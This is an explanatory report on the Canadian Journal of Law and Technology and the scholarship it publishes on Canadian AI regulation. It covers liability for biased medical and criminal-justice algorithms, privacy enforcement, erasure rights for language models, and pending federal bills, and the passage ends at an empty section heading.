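# The Canadian Journal of Law and Technology and its scholarship on AI regulation

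## What is the Canadian Journal of Law and Technology?

The Canadian Journal of Law and Technology (CJLT) is a law journal devoted to information technology law. It has come out twice a year, in spring and fall, since 2002. Its home is the Law and Technology Institute, a research and teaching centre at Dalhousie University's Schulich School of Law in Halifax, Nova Scotia, and its publisher is Thomson Carswell, a commercial legal publisher. The Canadian Journal of Law and Technology's *About This Journal* page gives its field as internet law, privacy, electronic commerce, biotechnology, intellectual property and the commercialization of research, with a mainly Canadian focus. AI is not on that list. It entered the journal through older subjects such as surveillance and employment, and by 2026 it filled a whole issue. (A separate education journal, the Canadian Journal of Learning and Technology,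 has the same initials.)

### Editors, review and access

Two Dalhousie law professors, Maria C. Dugas and Lucie Guibault, edit the journal. Dugas teaches copyright and tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful harm. Guibault specializes in international and comparative copyright. An older Dalhousie website still lists Robert Currie with Guibault under "Editorial Team", but the journal's board page, as of February 2026, lists Dugas as co-editor and Currie as a board member. Eight of the ten board members are academics, four of them at Dalhousie. The other two are David Fraser, a partner at the law firm McInnes Cooper, and John Gregory, a lawyer at Ontario's Ministry of the Attorney General.

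The journal also has a formal tie to practising lawyers. Its home page has the subtitle "Official journal of IT.Can" and gives IT.Can's full name as the Canadian Internet Lawyers Association. That name is probably out of date, and IT.Can is most likely the old name of the Canadian Technology Law Association, or CAN-TECH. Dalhousie University's *Journals* page lists an IT.CAN Newsletter as the institute's other publication, while another Dalhousie page calls the newsletter CANTECH and names Currie and Fraser as the people behind it. Currie and Fraser (2024) write it for CAN-TECH members.

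The Canadian Journal of Law and Technology's mixed readership helps explain its range of contents. According to its *Policies*, the editors want a balance between scholarship and shorter, practical pieces. A scholarly article runs to roughly 6,000 to 12,500 words and must develop a thesis. A comment, at 2,500 to 5,000 words, addresses one current problem, often a court decision or a new bill, and may recommend a change in the law. Book reviews are shorter still. Copyright holders may submit a piece to the managing editor in English or French if no other journal has published it or is considering it.

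The journal's policies mention an "editorial decision process" but don't say whether outside experts read the manuscript, how many do, or whether they know the author's name. The clearest evidence of peer review covers only one issue. *New publication highlights Windsor Law role in global AI and robotics policy*, a University of Windsor news item by Meikle, describes the journal's 2026 collection on robotics as peer-reviewed. Ordinary issues probably get some review too, but the journal's published rules don't confirm it. This matters a little more than usual because Teresa Scassa, a University of Ottawa law professor who sits on the board, has co-written at least two of the journal's articles. That is normal in a small field, but a reader might reasonably want to know who assesses a board member's work.

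Subscribers get current issues from Thomson Carswell, in print or online, and everyone else uses the archive that Dalhousie keeps on the web. Readers without a subscription can open some of the newest work but not some of the older work. The law school's online repository has a PDF for every item in the first issue of 2026, but for only one of the four items in volume 22, number 2, an earlier issue. At least one 2026 article, Szilagyi and Pavlović's *Consensus ad artificialis*, also has a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and reuse it with credit. The journal's home page is not a reliable way to find the latest issue, since it has kept one from 2023 under the heading "Current Issue".

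### How AI entered the contents

The journal was publishing on AI before ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot released in November 2022, made it a popular subject. In *Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Healthcare*, Henderson, Flood and Scassa (2022) asked whether Canadian law would protect patients from discrimination by medical AI. They recommended ways for governments and innovators to counter algorithmic bias and data bias, which are unfair results caused by a system's design and by the data it learned from, respectively.

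Articles in the next few issues mostly treated AI as a new development in established areas of law. In volume 20, number 1, the journal published Subhah Wadhawan's article on social media, machine learning and racialized surveillance alongside two pieces on data protection and personal property. The first issue of 2023 included Fife Ogunde's piece on employment standards for workers managed by algorithms. The second issue of volume 21, which the Canadian Journal of Law and Technology (2024) dates to the following year, included Gideon Christian's piece on a legal framework for AI in criminal justice and Ruth Bankey's on putting AI ethics into practice.

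The Canadian Journal of Law and Technology comes out twice a year, so some delay in covering generative AI, which produces text or images on request, was hard to avoid. Amanda Turnbull's article on the legal and ethical implications of ChatGPT appeared in volume 22, number 1 (Canadian Journal of Law and Technology, 2024), more than a year after the chatbot's release, alongside articles on cryptocurrency mining and video-game modifications. The next issue was the first dominated by AI. Katie Szilagyi wrote on ChatGPT, Cate Palm on erasure rights and companies' use of large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots), and Margaret Wilson on company directors who rely on AI. The first issue of 2026 covered a wider mix of topics (Canadian Journal of Law and Technology, 2026). It included a comment by Tamie Dolny and Methura Sinnadurai on AI tools and privacy, and an article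 by Wilson on the recommendation algorithms of streaming services.

The contents pages for volume 20, number 1, and for the five issues from volume 21, number 1, to volume 23, number 1, list 25 items. Ten of them have AI, machine learning, a language model, ChatGPT or an algorithm in the title. Titles are a crude measure, and this count leaves out a review by Matthew Tse on the "legal singularity" that probably belongs in it. Still, the count shows that AI had become one of the journal's several main subjects.

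### We Robot and the 2026 special issue

Volume 23, number 2 of the journal is a special issue that grew out of We Robot, an annual conference on the law and policy of robotics. Three law professors, Michael Froomkin, Ryan Calo and Ian Kerr, founded the conference in 2012. The issue's introduction, *We Robot 2025* (Thomasen and Dunn, 2026), explains that the 2025 meeting was the first held in person in Canada. Kristen Thomasen, who holds a chair in law, robotics and society at the University of Windsor, hosted it there from April 3 to 5. Her co-author, Suzie Dunn, works at Dalhousie, the journal's home university.

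The conference differs from an ordinary law conference mainly in who attends and how they discuss the papers. According to the programme on the University of Windsor's *We Robot 2025* page, the first day consisted of beginners' classes, first on machine learning, then law, then robots. Over the next two days, authors presented papers, and the organisers assigned each paper or panel a discussant, someone other than the author who responds to the work. AJung Moon of McGill University, who had co-taught the robots class, responded to a study of how the public perceives expressive robots by three researchers at Oregon State University. Scassa responded to a panel on AI governance, where Jennifer Raso of McGill presented a paper on regulatory interoperability, the aim of making different countries' AI rules work together smoothly. There was also a poster session and a robot-themed art party.

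Thomasen and Dunn wanted an interdisciplinary issue because they think that regulating robots and AI well takes more than legal knowledge. Thomasen told Meikle that the legal problems of AI and robotics "don't exist in isolation". A rule about what a machine must do depends on what engineers can make it do, and a rule about harm depends on how people use the machine in a hospital or a workplace. The editors also wanted to show the growing links between technology-law scholars in different countries and to inform policy while Canada was still deciding how to govern AI.

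One article in the collection is clearly interdisciplinary. Thomasen wrote it with three co-authors from McMaster University on AI-generated media of "medicalized children", and Meikle counts medicine and engineering among the fields that the collection draws on. Other conference papers published in the journal have only legal scholars as authors: Raso's paper, Shanthi Senthe's on facial recognition at professional football games, and Szilagyi and Marina Pavlović's on contracts and generative AI, which shared the conference's paper prize. Their contact with other fields came mainly through the conference. Meikle also credits the issue with extending the conference's impact into policy conversations, but she was writing for the host university and names no policy that it affected.

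### The law the journal's authors write about

Canada's constitution divides lawmaking power between the federal Parliament and the provinces. Parliament makes criminal law and regulates trade and commerce. The provinces run the hospitals and make law on "property and civil rights", a broad category that includes contracts, most liability for injury and most employment. No single government can therefore regulate every use of AI. Other laws still apply to AI when there is no AI statute. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2024* (2024), a guide for practising lawyers, found no AI-specific law in force in Canada but advised businesses to comply with federal and provincial privacy law, consumer protection law, human rights law, criminal law and the rules of their own industry.

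Much of Canada's AI regulation comes from privacy law, because AI systems so often use personal information. The main federal statute for the private sector is the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which is about 25 years old. It covers personal information that organizations collect, use or disclose in the course of commercial activities. Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia have their own private-sector privacy laws, which largely replace PIPEDA there. PIPEDA's best-known weakness is enforcement. The federal Privacy Commissioner acts largely as an ombudsman, according to the law firm Blakes. He can investigate a complaint and recommend a remedy, but he cannot order a company to comply.

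In June 2022 the federal government tried to replace PIPEDA's privacy rules and regulate AI in one bill. This was Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, and it had three parts:

- The Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA) would have replaced the privacy rules in PIPEDA.
- The Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal Act would have created a tribunal to hear appeals from the Privacy Commissioner's decisions and impose penalties.
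- The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) would have regulated AI systems, with its main duties falling on those it called "high-impact".

The Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022) record shows that the government introduced Bill C-27 on June 16, 2022, and that the House of Commons approved it in principle on April 24, 2023, in two votes that the government won by 205 to 109 and 203 to 112. A committee then discussed it at 34 meetings over the year to September 26, 2024, but never sent it back to the House. On January 6, 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and that the Governor General had agreed to prorogue Parliament, which ends a session. Bill C-27 had not yet received royal assent, the final step in making a law, and the law firm Fasken (2025) noted that prorogation terminated every such bill.

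### Where federal law stands now

The government has since returned to privacy reform, but without a general AI law to succeed AIDA. The federal AI minister, Evan Solomon, introduced Bill C-36 in the House of Commons on June 15, 2026. It would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with a new Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) counts the bill as the third attempt at privacy reform in six years, after a 2020 bill and Bill C-27, and finds that the new law would still be based on consent, as PIPEDA is. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, calls the bill narrower and more focused than Bill C-27.

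Bill C-36 carries penalties of $10 million or up to 3 percent of global revenue, according to *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026). The dispute is over who would enforce it. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on Bill C-36*, Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne (2026) welcomed the bill as a pivotal step, although it would move oversight of private-sector privacy from his office to a new Digital Safety Commission. Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, reports widespread concern about that transfer among Canadian privacy experts.

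The same commission would enforce part of what Ottawa now proposes for AI. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, had its first reading on June 10, 2026, and the law firm Gowling WLG treats the two bills as parts of one framework. Bill C-34 would bar children under 16 from social media and require companies that run AI chatbots to act "responsibly." *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), a Canadian Press story on paNOW, explains that the bill includes crisis protocols for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence, as well as measures against harmful content. These chatbot rules would cover one kind of product, whereas AIDA would have covered AI systems across the economy. In July, Solomon also opened a public consultation on the transparency of AI systems, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Human or AI bot?* (2026).

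Neither bill was law when Parliament returned from its summer break on September 21, 2026. Canada still had no general federal statute on AI, and PIPEDA was still in force. After reviewing the steps Bill C-36 requires before its rules take effect, Geist concluded that even if the bill passed, Canadians would probably see no substantive privacy reform until 2030 or later.

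## What do its articles say about automated decisions and who is liable for them?

An automated decision is a decision about someone that software makes or helps a person make. Canada has no general AI statute, so anyone with a complaint about such a decision has to rely on older law. Three of the journal's articles examine how well that law works in hospitals, criminal courts and contracts. The most detailed is the 2022 article on health care by Henderson, Flood and Scassa, who conclude that a patient who suffers discrimination from a medical AI tool would have trouble winning under any of the usual remedies.

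### Two kinds of bias in medical AI

Henderson and colleagues are concerned with tools that treat people differently because of a trait such as race or sex when there is no clinical, moral or legal reason to. Sometimes there is a legitimate reason. Men and women respond differently to some heart treatments, so a tool that ignored sex could serve one group badly. A developer therefore can't solve the problem just by deleting race and sex from the data.

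Algorithmic bias comes from a tool's design. A developer decides what counts as success and which features the software should weigh, and often chooses a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for the thing that matters. Henderson and colleagues give the example of a tool that infers income from postal codes and then predicts heart disease. Two neighbours would get the same score even if one was at much greater risk. Software that learns from data can also end up using a bad proxy by itself, even if the original code has no mistakes.

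Data bias comes from the records that the software learns from, which sometimes leave people out. Developers have built more than 1,300 AI applications for adult critical care with MIMIC-III, a database from one large hospital in Boston, whose patients may have little in common with those in rural Canada or an Indigenous community. Henderson and colleagues also cite skin-image tools that are less accurate for Black patients and chest-image tools that are less accurate for women. In a review of 226 AI models for COVID-19 that they cite, the reviewers found a high risk of bias in 97 percent of the models. In 42 percent of those cases, the cause was training data that did not represent the intended patients.

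Even records that include everyone can reflect unequal treatment. Epic Systems, an American health software company, developed a model to predict which patients would miss their appointments, so that clinics could double-book them. If both patients came, each got less of the doctor's time. One facility removed ethnicity and economic class from the model, but its predictions were still biased because the records of past visits reflected unequal access to care. Another American tool used patients' past medical costs to predict who needed extra help. Black patients had more illnesses on average than white patients but faced more barriers to care, so their costs understated their needs.

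The cost example shows how hard it is to separate the two kinds of bias. Henderson and colleagues present it as a problem in the data, but the billing records may have been accurate. The developer mistakenly treated spending as a measure of sickness, which did damage because spending was unequal. This overlap matters for liability because a developer can blame the data, while a hospital that supplied the data can blame the design.

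The article acknowledges that doctors discriminate too, but presents software as the greater concern because one application can replace many separate decision-makers and repeat the same error across all their patients. Staff also tend to defer to a computer's recommendation (automation bias) and may not understand how the software reached it.

### One patient and three remedies

Suppose a hospital uses software to check photographs of moles for skin cancer, and the developer trained it mostly on pictures of white patients. The software gives a Black patient a low-risk score, and her doctor sends her home. A year later, another clinic finds the cancer. This example follows the pattern of the skin-image tools above. Henderson and colleagues discuss three kinds of claim she could bring, all of them ex post, meaning they offer redress only after the harm.

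She could start by suing the developer, the hospital or the doctor for negligence. She has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell below the required standard and caused her injury. The doctor may answer that relying on the software was reasonable. To win against the developer for negligent design, she has to prove that the software had a defect that created an unreasonable risk and caused her injury, and that a reasonable alternative design was available at the time. This is very difficult if the software is a "black box", whose workings may be obscure even to its developer. The developer could also reply that no better collection of images existed, which is plausible given the paper's account of Canadian health data.

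In a human rights complaint, the patient would have to show that race was, more probably than not, a factor in how the hospital treated her, but not that anyone was careless. General statistics about unequal health care may not be enough, because she needs evidence that connects race to her own case. The software was worse at reading darker skin, but nobody had entered her race into it. The law is also unclear on how much a trait must influence an AI tool's output before there is discrimination. The training data would be her most helpful evidence, but a data-sharing contract may keep it secret. Even a good claim could take years and bring a small award. Henderson and colleagues illustrate the delays with the federal human rights tribunal, which had 345 active complaints at the end of 2020 after its backlog had grown for three years.

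Her last option is section 15 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which guarantees equality. The Charter binds governments, and it applies to a hospital only when the hospital is carrying out a specific government policy or program. Even if it applies, the patient must deal with *Ewert v. Canada*, a 2018 Supreme Court decision about risk assessment tools used on an Indigenous prisoner. The Court dismissed Ewert's equality claim because a greater risk of inaccuracy for Indigenous people did not amount to discrimination. He had to prove that the tools actually overestimated or underestimated Indigenous people's risk and led to a different outcome. The patient would need the same kind of proof about cancer scores, and the developer has most of the data.

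Henderson and colleagues think a claimant may find it impossible to gather this evidence. That is probably right for one patient with a claim about a new product. It is less convincing when outside researchers have already tested the tool, as they had with the cost-based score, because a published error rate by race would help with all three claims. The difficulty of gathering evidence is therefore another reason for independent testing, which Henderson and colleagues also want.

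### Gaps in the rules for medical devices

Ex ante rules apply before anyone uses a product. The main ones for medical AI are in the federal Food and Drugs Act and its device regulations, under which most manufacturers have to show Health Canada, the federal health department, that a device is safe and effective before they can sell it. Henderson and colleagues examined these rules as they stood in early 2022 and found several gaps:

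- Health Canada's definition of a device left out software that supports a doctor's decision but stops short of diagnosing or treating a patient in the near term. Scheduling software and insurers' risk scores were also outside its authority.
- The licensing rules applied to sales, including leases. A hospital could build an adaptive tool, one that goes on learning from new patients, and use it on its own patients without a licence.
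- The rules assumed that a product stays the same after approval. Health Canada had not yet approved any adaptive tool, though it was considering a more flexible process that Parliament created in 2019 for "advanced therapeutic products".

The first gap is the most serious for the paper's proposal that Health Canada treat bias as a safety issue. The Epic model was scheduling software, and health networks and insurers used scores like the cost-based one to decide who should get extra care. A Canadian version of either would probably not need a device licence. The paper acknowledges this limit, and also that some discrimination harms a patient's dignity without making the treatment unsafe. It leaves these cases to the provinces.

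For devices that do need a licence, Henderson and colleagues would require manufacturers to disclose the software's training data, the goal it optimizes and how it makes predictions, and to analyze how well the data represents patients. Health Canada could require an audit by a certified outsider and keep checking for unequal results after approval, perhaps with its own software. Henderson was a salaried Health Canada employee when he co-wrote the article, but he and his co-authors state that the department had no part in it.

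Where good data is unavailable, the paper suggests a warning label. In the skin cancer example, the label would tell the doctor not to put much trust in a low-risk score for a patient with dark skin. That could have saved her a year. But the developer could also point to the label in court as proof that the doctor was warned. The paper cautions that if these labels become too common, doctors will ignore them, and developers will use them to pass liability to doctors and hospitals.

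The authors also recommend that hospitals ask for audits before buying a tool, and that governments update human rights laws and give more money to the agencies that enforce them. They raise the possibility of federal criminal penalties for discrimination caused by biased products, but leave the details to a later paper.

These measures will not work well without better data. Canadian administrative records contain little information on race, provinces keep health records in incompatible forms, and the officials who control the data often read privacy law cautiously. Henderson and colleagues therefore want governments to collect and share more health data, including data on race, while working with Indigenous governments that claim authority over their own communities' information. Otherwise, many developers could not comply with a duty to use representative data because they cannot get it.

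### Predicting who will reoffend

Courts and prisons have long used risk assessments to estimate how likely someone is to commit another crime. In *Legal Framework for the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technology*, Christian (2024) traces these tools from their first generation to current AI systems, examines how they can produce biased results, and develops a concept he calls algorithmic racism. He is a law professor at the University of Calgary and has written about the same problems for lawyers and for the Law Commission of Ontario, a law reform agency.

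D'Andrea and Christian (2025), in *AI and the Assessment of Risk in Bail, Sentencing and Recidivism*, describe four generations of risk assessment tools. In the first, a professional judges each person individually. People still make the assessments in the second and third, but algorithms make them in the fourth. All of these tools combine facts that a person cannot change, such as age at first arrest, with others that can change, such as unemployment or drug use.

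D'Andrea and Christian find three sources of bias in the AI tools. A developer may design a tool to reach a desired result, such as a fixed approval rate. The tool may learn from historical records of unfair policing and sentencing, or an institution may use it on people unlike those in its training data. The first is close to what Henderson and colleagues call algorithmic bias, and the other two are forms of data bias.

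Canadian police records show how the historical problem could arise. Christian (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Racism and the Canadian Criminal Justice System*, points to "carding", the practice of police street checks. Critics faulted police in Toronto, Edmonton and Halifax for carding because it disproportionately targeted young Black and Indigenous people. More checks produce more records, and software trained on those records could then rate people as more dangerous because police checked them more often.

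Christian uses "algorithmic racism" to mean systemic, race-based bias that arises when AI tools analyze data for a decision and that leads to unfair outcomes for people of a particular race, even if nobody intends it. The term overlaps with data bias, but he uses it to stress that this racism is harder to see than open racism, because it lies in old data and people tend to trust technology as colour-blind. He draws here on critical race theory, a school of legal thought whose scholars argue that ignoring race can preserve racial inequality. The word "unfair" makes his definition difficult, because people can disagree about which differences in scores are unfair and which reflect a real difference in risk.

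The news organization ProPublica found that COMPAS, a commercial tool widely used in American courts, wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. D'Andrea and Christian take this as a sign that such tools can perpetuate racial bias.

One could reply that judges and parole officers are biased too, and that software that treated similar cases alike might be an improvement on them, even with serious flaws. ProPublica compared Black and white defendants who all had COMPAS scores, so its comparison doesn't settle whether COMPAS is an improvement on judges who worked without it.

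Christian partly answers this reply. He and D'Andrea accept that human assessors have passed off their instincts as professional opinion and treated similar people differently. But they argue that software trained on those decisions repeats the bias and makes it harder to challenge, because a defence lawyer can cross-examine a psychologist but not a formula that a company keeps as a trade secret. This is a good argument against assuming that software is neutral, but it doesn't show that courts would decide more fairly without it. Showing that would require comparing similar cases decided with and without a score.

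One American case gives a rough idea of how much a risk score can affect a sentence. After Paul Zilly stole a lawn mower in Wisconsin, his lawyer and the prosecutor agreed on 12 months in prison. The judge saw a COMPAS score that predicted a high risk of violent crime and gave him 24 months instead. An appeal later reduced the sentence to 18 months, which the judge said would have been the likely sentence without COMPAS. By the judge's account, the score was responsible for about half of the increase and ordinary human judgment for the rest.

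In his 2020 column, Christian accepted that risk scores could help judges and did not call for a ban. He wanted judges to treat a score as one factor among many and to overrule it when it didn't fit the rest of the evidence. His main worry about sentencing was that lawyers and probation officers tend to treat a high score as a fact about the person in court, when it means that people with similar traits have often reoffended.

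### Can an offender see how the score works?

American and Canadian courts have differed on whether people are entitled to know how an automated tool scored them. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a six-year sentence based partly on COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, although the offender could not see how it worked. In *May v. Ferndale Institution* (2005), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a computerized rating that prison officials had used to move inmates from minimum to medium security. The inmates knew which factors the rating included but not how much each one counted. The Court ruled that they were entitled to the scoring method and that withholding it was a major breach of procedural fairness.

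*Ferndale* helps offenders but does not give them a general right to inspect an algorithm. The Court did not apply the stronger disclosure rule for criminal trials, because the inmates had already been convicted. D'Andrea and Christian infer that the stronger rule might not apply at sentencing either. The prison service also did not rely on trade secrets to justify its refusal, so the case doesn't decide what happens when a software company does.

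*Ewert* also looks more useful here than it did for the patient with skin cancer. Ewert's equality claim failed, but the Court held that the prison service's statutory duty to take reasonable steps to keep its information accurate applied to the results of risk tools. A specific duty may therefore protect people better than a broad right to equality, because it requires the institution using a tool to check it. That supports Henderson and colleagues' argument for ex ante rules, although their article cites *Ewert* only for the failed equality claim.

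It is unclear how far Canada already uses AI for these decisions. D'Andrea and Christian wrote in April 2025 that AI risk tools were not yet in use in Canadian criminal justice. However, drbeny's blog post *When the Algorithm Decides* reports that Ontario jails have used an AI tool called SAFER since 2021 to score prisoners from 0 to 100 and set their security level. The post is weak evidence by itself, and the disagreement may depend on what counts as AI. Christian wrote in 2020 that the Canadian system was making increasing use of "algorithmic tools", which could include much simpler software.

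### Contracts and generative AI

A contract depends on agreement, and courts usually decide whether people agreed by asking what their words and conduct would mean to a reasonable person. Szilagyi and Pavlović examine how generative AI affects the formation, performance and interpretation of contracts. They distinguish three roles for the technology: contract drafter, contract taker and contract self-helper.

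Existing law can probably absorb the drafting role most easily. People already sign contracts that someone else wrote, and courts generally hold them to the terms. The same reasoning could apply to someone who signs a text that software wrote. Acceptance is harder because, when a company's software accepts terms that nobody at the company has read, a court can still examine the words, but it is less obvious whose conduct shows agreement.

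Szilagyi and Pavlović compare generative AI with boilerplate, the standard terms that businesses give to thousands of customers who can't negotiate them. They ask whether the technology worsens boilerplate's familiar problems or creates fundamentally new ones. Their concerns include the weak position of individual users against large AI companies and the difficulty of expressing a precise legal meaning through automation. The second matters to any firm that lets software write its contracts, because a small change of wording can change who has to pay for a loss.

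Before ChatGPT, Martin-Bariteau and Pavlović (2021) wrote in *AI and Contract Law* that the growing use of AI in contracting did not pose significant challenges to contract law. By 2026, Pavlović and Szilagyi were asking "existential questions" about the future role of contract law. Pavlović may have changed her mind, but software that can write a whole contract on request also raises questions that earlier tools did not.

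### Extending old law or writing new rules

Henderson and colleagues ask for the most new rules, though many would fit into existing systems such as device licensing and human rights law. They do not propose strict liability, which would make a developer pay for harm from a defective tool without proof of carelessness. In the skin cancer example, strict liability would spare the patient from proving carelessness, but she would still have to prove that the tool was defective and that the defect caused her late diagnosis.

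According to the University of Calgary, Christian also wants a new legal framework that makes the use of AI in criminal justice more efficient, fair, transparent and accountable. Yet his 2020 column relies heavily on principles that Canadian courts already recognize, especially procedural fairness and individualized sentencing. A new statute could turn those principles into duties that apply before a hearing, so that prisoners and defendants wouldn't each have to fight for access to the same formula.

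Szilagyi and Pavlović address a theoretical question that comes before any choice between old law and new rules. A legislature could assign the losses from a bad AI contract to the user or the software company, but a court would first have to decide whether a contract existed.

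## What do its articles say about privacy and AI?

Privacy law applies earlier than the remedies for a bad decision. A company can break it as soon as it collects someone's information, while a patient or prisoner has to wait until software has done some harm before seeking a remedy. How much privacy law protects people depends on what a regulator can do when a company breaks it.

### Four regulators and one company

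Canada's federal commissioner has little enforcement power under PIPEDA, which allows fines of at most $100,000, and only for a few kinds of violation. The CPPA would have added administrative penalties of up to $10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, and criminal fines of up to $25 million or 5 percent, according to the law firm Torys in *Litigation Trends 2022* (2022).

Rostama and Scassa (2023), in *The Future of Data Protection Enforcement in Canada*, start from a problem that larger penalties would create. They imagine a company that shares huge amounts of personal data in ways its privacy policies don't allow. The federal commissioner investigates jointly with the commissioners of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, and each finds a breach of a different statute. They ask whether the company should pay four penalties or one. If each regulator could impose a penalty of 3 percent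 of global revenue, the four would total 12 percent for the same conduct.

The scenario resembles a 2021 case in which the same four commissioners jointly investigated Clearview AI, which had gathered facial data from the internet to build facial recognition software. The federal commissioner found that collecting this data without people's knowledge or consent violated PIPEDA, according to *Privacy and Artificial Intelligence in Canada* (2025), published in the Library of Parliament's HillNotes.

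Rostama and Scassa look to Europe for lessons. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, sets one standard but leaves enforcement to national authorities. When a company operates in several countries, the authority where it has its main base usually leads the case, and the others can object to its draft decision. This avoids many separate fines, but it makes every country depend on the lead authority. Many critics blame particular national authorities for weak enforcement across borders, but Gentile and Lynskey, in *Deficient by Design*, find more systemic flaws in the procedures.

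Canada couldn't easily copy the European model because its commissioners enforce separate federal and provincial laws, whereas Europe's national authorities all enforce the same regulation. A lead regulator in Canada could not decide for the others unless their legislatures agreed.

Rostama and Scassa's article appeared while Bill C-27 was before Parliament. The CPPA has since lapsed, but Gowling WLG reports that Bill C-36 contains the same maximum penalties. The main change, according to the law firm WeirFoulds, is that the new Digital Safety Commission would impose them, rather than the tribunal planned in Bill C-27. McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's new privacy regulator* makes the practical case for a single body, which could reduce fragmented enforcement. In *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 275*, Geist and David Loukidelis, a former privacy commissioner, discussed the opposing view that taking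 enforcement away from the existing commissioner is an unnecessary risk.

The new commission would replace only the federal regulator, so Rostama and Scassa's question would remain. Quebec's regulator has been able to impose strong penalties since September 2023. Ottawa would also have to decide again whether each provincial law is similar enough to apply in place of the federal one. If it isn't, the federal law would prevail, according to MLT Aikins' *Implications of Canada's proposed privacy overhaul Bill C-36 for organizations*.

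### Students' recordings and a supplier's software

Companies that sell AI tools often want personal information both to provide the service and to improve the product. In *Balancing the Use of AI with Canadian Privacy Rights*, Dolny and Sinnadurai (2025) discuss a case in which the second use caused much of the trouble. (The journal's website dates the issue 2026, but the article's recommended citation gives 2025.) McMaster University had used Respondus, a program that monitors students during online exams, and in February 2024 Ontario's privacy commissioner reported on a complaint her own office had started about it.

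The commissioner accepted that a university can lawfully collect personal information to supervise exams. But according to Mondaq's *IPC clarifies its position on notification and consent*, students could not choose whether to let Respondus use their recordings to improve its system. The university's contract with the company also did not protect the information well enough. WeirFoulds reports that McMaster ran a pilot project and assessed the privacy risks before adopting the software, but did not fully consider where the training data came from or whether the results might be biased.

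Dolny and Sinnadurai use the McMaster University case to outline a legal framework for in-house and government lawyers considering new AI tools. They warn of legal risk, especially where people don't know a tool is collecting their information or haven't consented. They also consider the case in light of privacy and AI legislation proposed in Ontario and across Canada. Bill C-36 would probably change little for McMaster, because the bill deals with commercial activity and Ontario's public-sector privacy law covers the university.

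### Why a model can keep what a company deletes

Suppose a student later asks for her recording to be deleted. The supplier can erase the file, but if it has already trained a model on the recording, erasing the file does nothing to the model. Palm (2025), in *Error 410 (Never) Gone*, examines the privacy risks of companies' large language models alongside Canada's erasure rights. (Error 410 is the code for a web page that is permanently gone.) A customer record that mentions a missed mortgage payment shows why erasure is difficult:

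1. During training, the model receives part of the record and predicts the words that come next.
2. The training software compares the prediction with the real words. It then slightly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the real words more likely.
3. The next text changes many of the same parameters again, starting from the values that the first record helped to set. After millions of texts, the effect of one record is mixed with the effects of all the others.
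4. The company deletes the record from its database. The parameters stay exactly as they were, and so does anything the model learned from the record.

A search engine is much easier to correct than a language model. Europe's right to be forgotten grew out of a court case about Google's search results, and a search company can comply by removing an entry. A language model has no such entry for each person. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, sees the same problem with Canadian deletion rights, because removing the original data doesn't necessarily remove its influence on the model. Yet Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues (2023) point out that systems built on language models are not exempt from the European right.

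The surest way to remove a record from a model is to retrain the model without it. Farella Braun + Martel's *Machine Unlearning* calls this method the cleanest but prohibitively expensive for large models. Developers can reduce the cost by splitting the training data among several smaller models, so they only need to retrain the one that used the record. They can also try to adjust the finished model until it no longer reproduces the information, though it is hard to prove that nothing remains. A filter that blocks certain answers is cheaper still, but it doesn't change the model's parameters.

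A business can avoid much of the problem by keeping customer records out of training and letting its language model look them up in a separate database. Once a record is deleted from that database, the model can no longer retrieve it. One record among millions may also leave little trace in a trained model. The risk is greater when the model has memorized a passage, which is more likely if it appeared many times in the training data.

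Palm's keywords include PIPEDA and Bill C-27, so part of the legal background to her article has lapsed. PIPEDA lets people correct inaccurate information, sometimes by deletion, and withdraw consent. Gittens, Poirier and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of the PPCDA, PIPEDA, Quebec's Privacy Act and PIPA*, explain that Bill C-36 would add a right to request disposal of information under an organization's control. The bill would also treat inferences about a person as personal information. That could help when a model produces a claim about someone, but a regulator or court might still have to decide whether the model's parameters count as personal information. Fasken also points to broader exceptions to consent in the bill, including for training AI on publicly accessible information, so people could lose some control over the use of their information in training.

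### Photographs of children in hospital campaigns

Information is even harder to delete once strangers have copied it. Hospitals and charities often raise money with photographs of sick children. *R-AI-sing the Questions*, a conference draft by Lysecki, Zúñiga-Villaneuva and colleagues, argues that these pictures now carry risks parents could not have foreseen when they agreed to them. Thomasen's three co-authors on the draft all work in pediatrics.

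The caption on a child's picture may give the child's name, age and diagnosis. Even without a caption, a visible insulin pump or the picture's presence on a cancer charity's website can reveal the illness. Face recognition and image search can then connect the picture to others of the same person, and age-prediction software can help match a toddler to an adult. Social media accounts may add the person's location, job and relatives. Others could then easily discover an adult's childhood illness, although she never consented to the picture's publication and has no practical way to undo it.

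Some harm has already occurred. Opponents of vaccination used the photograph of a girl who had died of cancer and blamed a vaccine for her death. In the authors' informal survey, families also said they had felt pressure to take part in hospital fundraising. The authors describe a possible future in which employers or insurers could use lists of "medically vulnerable" people for screening. This is much more speculative than the risk that someone will identify a child from a photograph.

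AI might also generate realistic pictures of sick children who do not exist, to use in place of photographs of real children. But a developer may have trained the image generator on photographs of people who never agreed to it, which moves the consent problem to a different group. The pictures could also be biased or unconvincing, and donors might object to them.

Bill C-36 would treat children's data as sensitive, according to The Next Web's *Canada wants to stop companies from using your data*, and organizations would need express consent to use sensitive information. The consent requirement would help little where a parent has already signed a form. The bill's disposal right wouldn't cover copies outside the organization's control. Some charitable fundraising may also not be commercial activity.

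### A mistaken match at a football game

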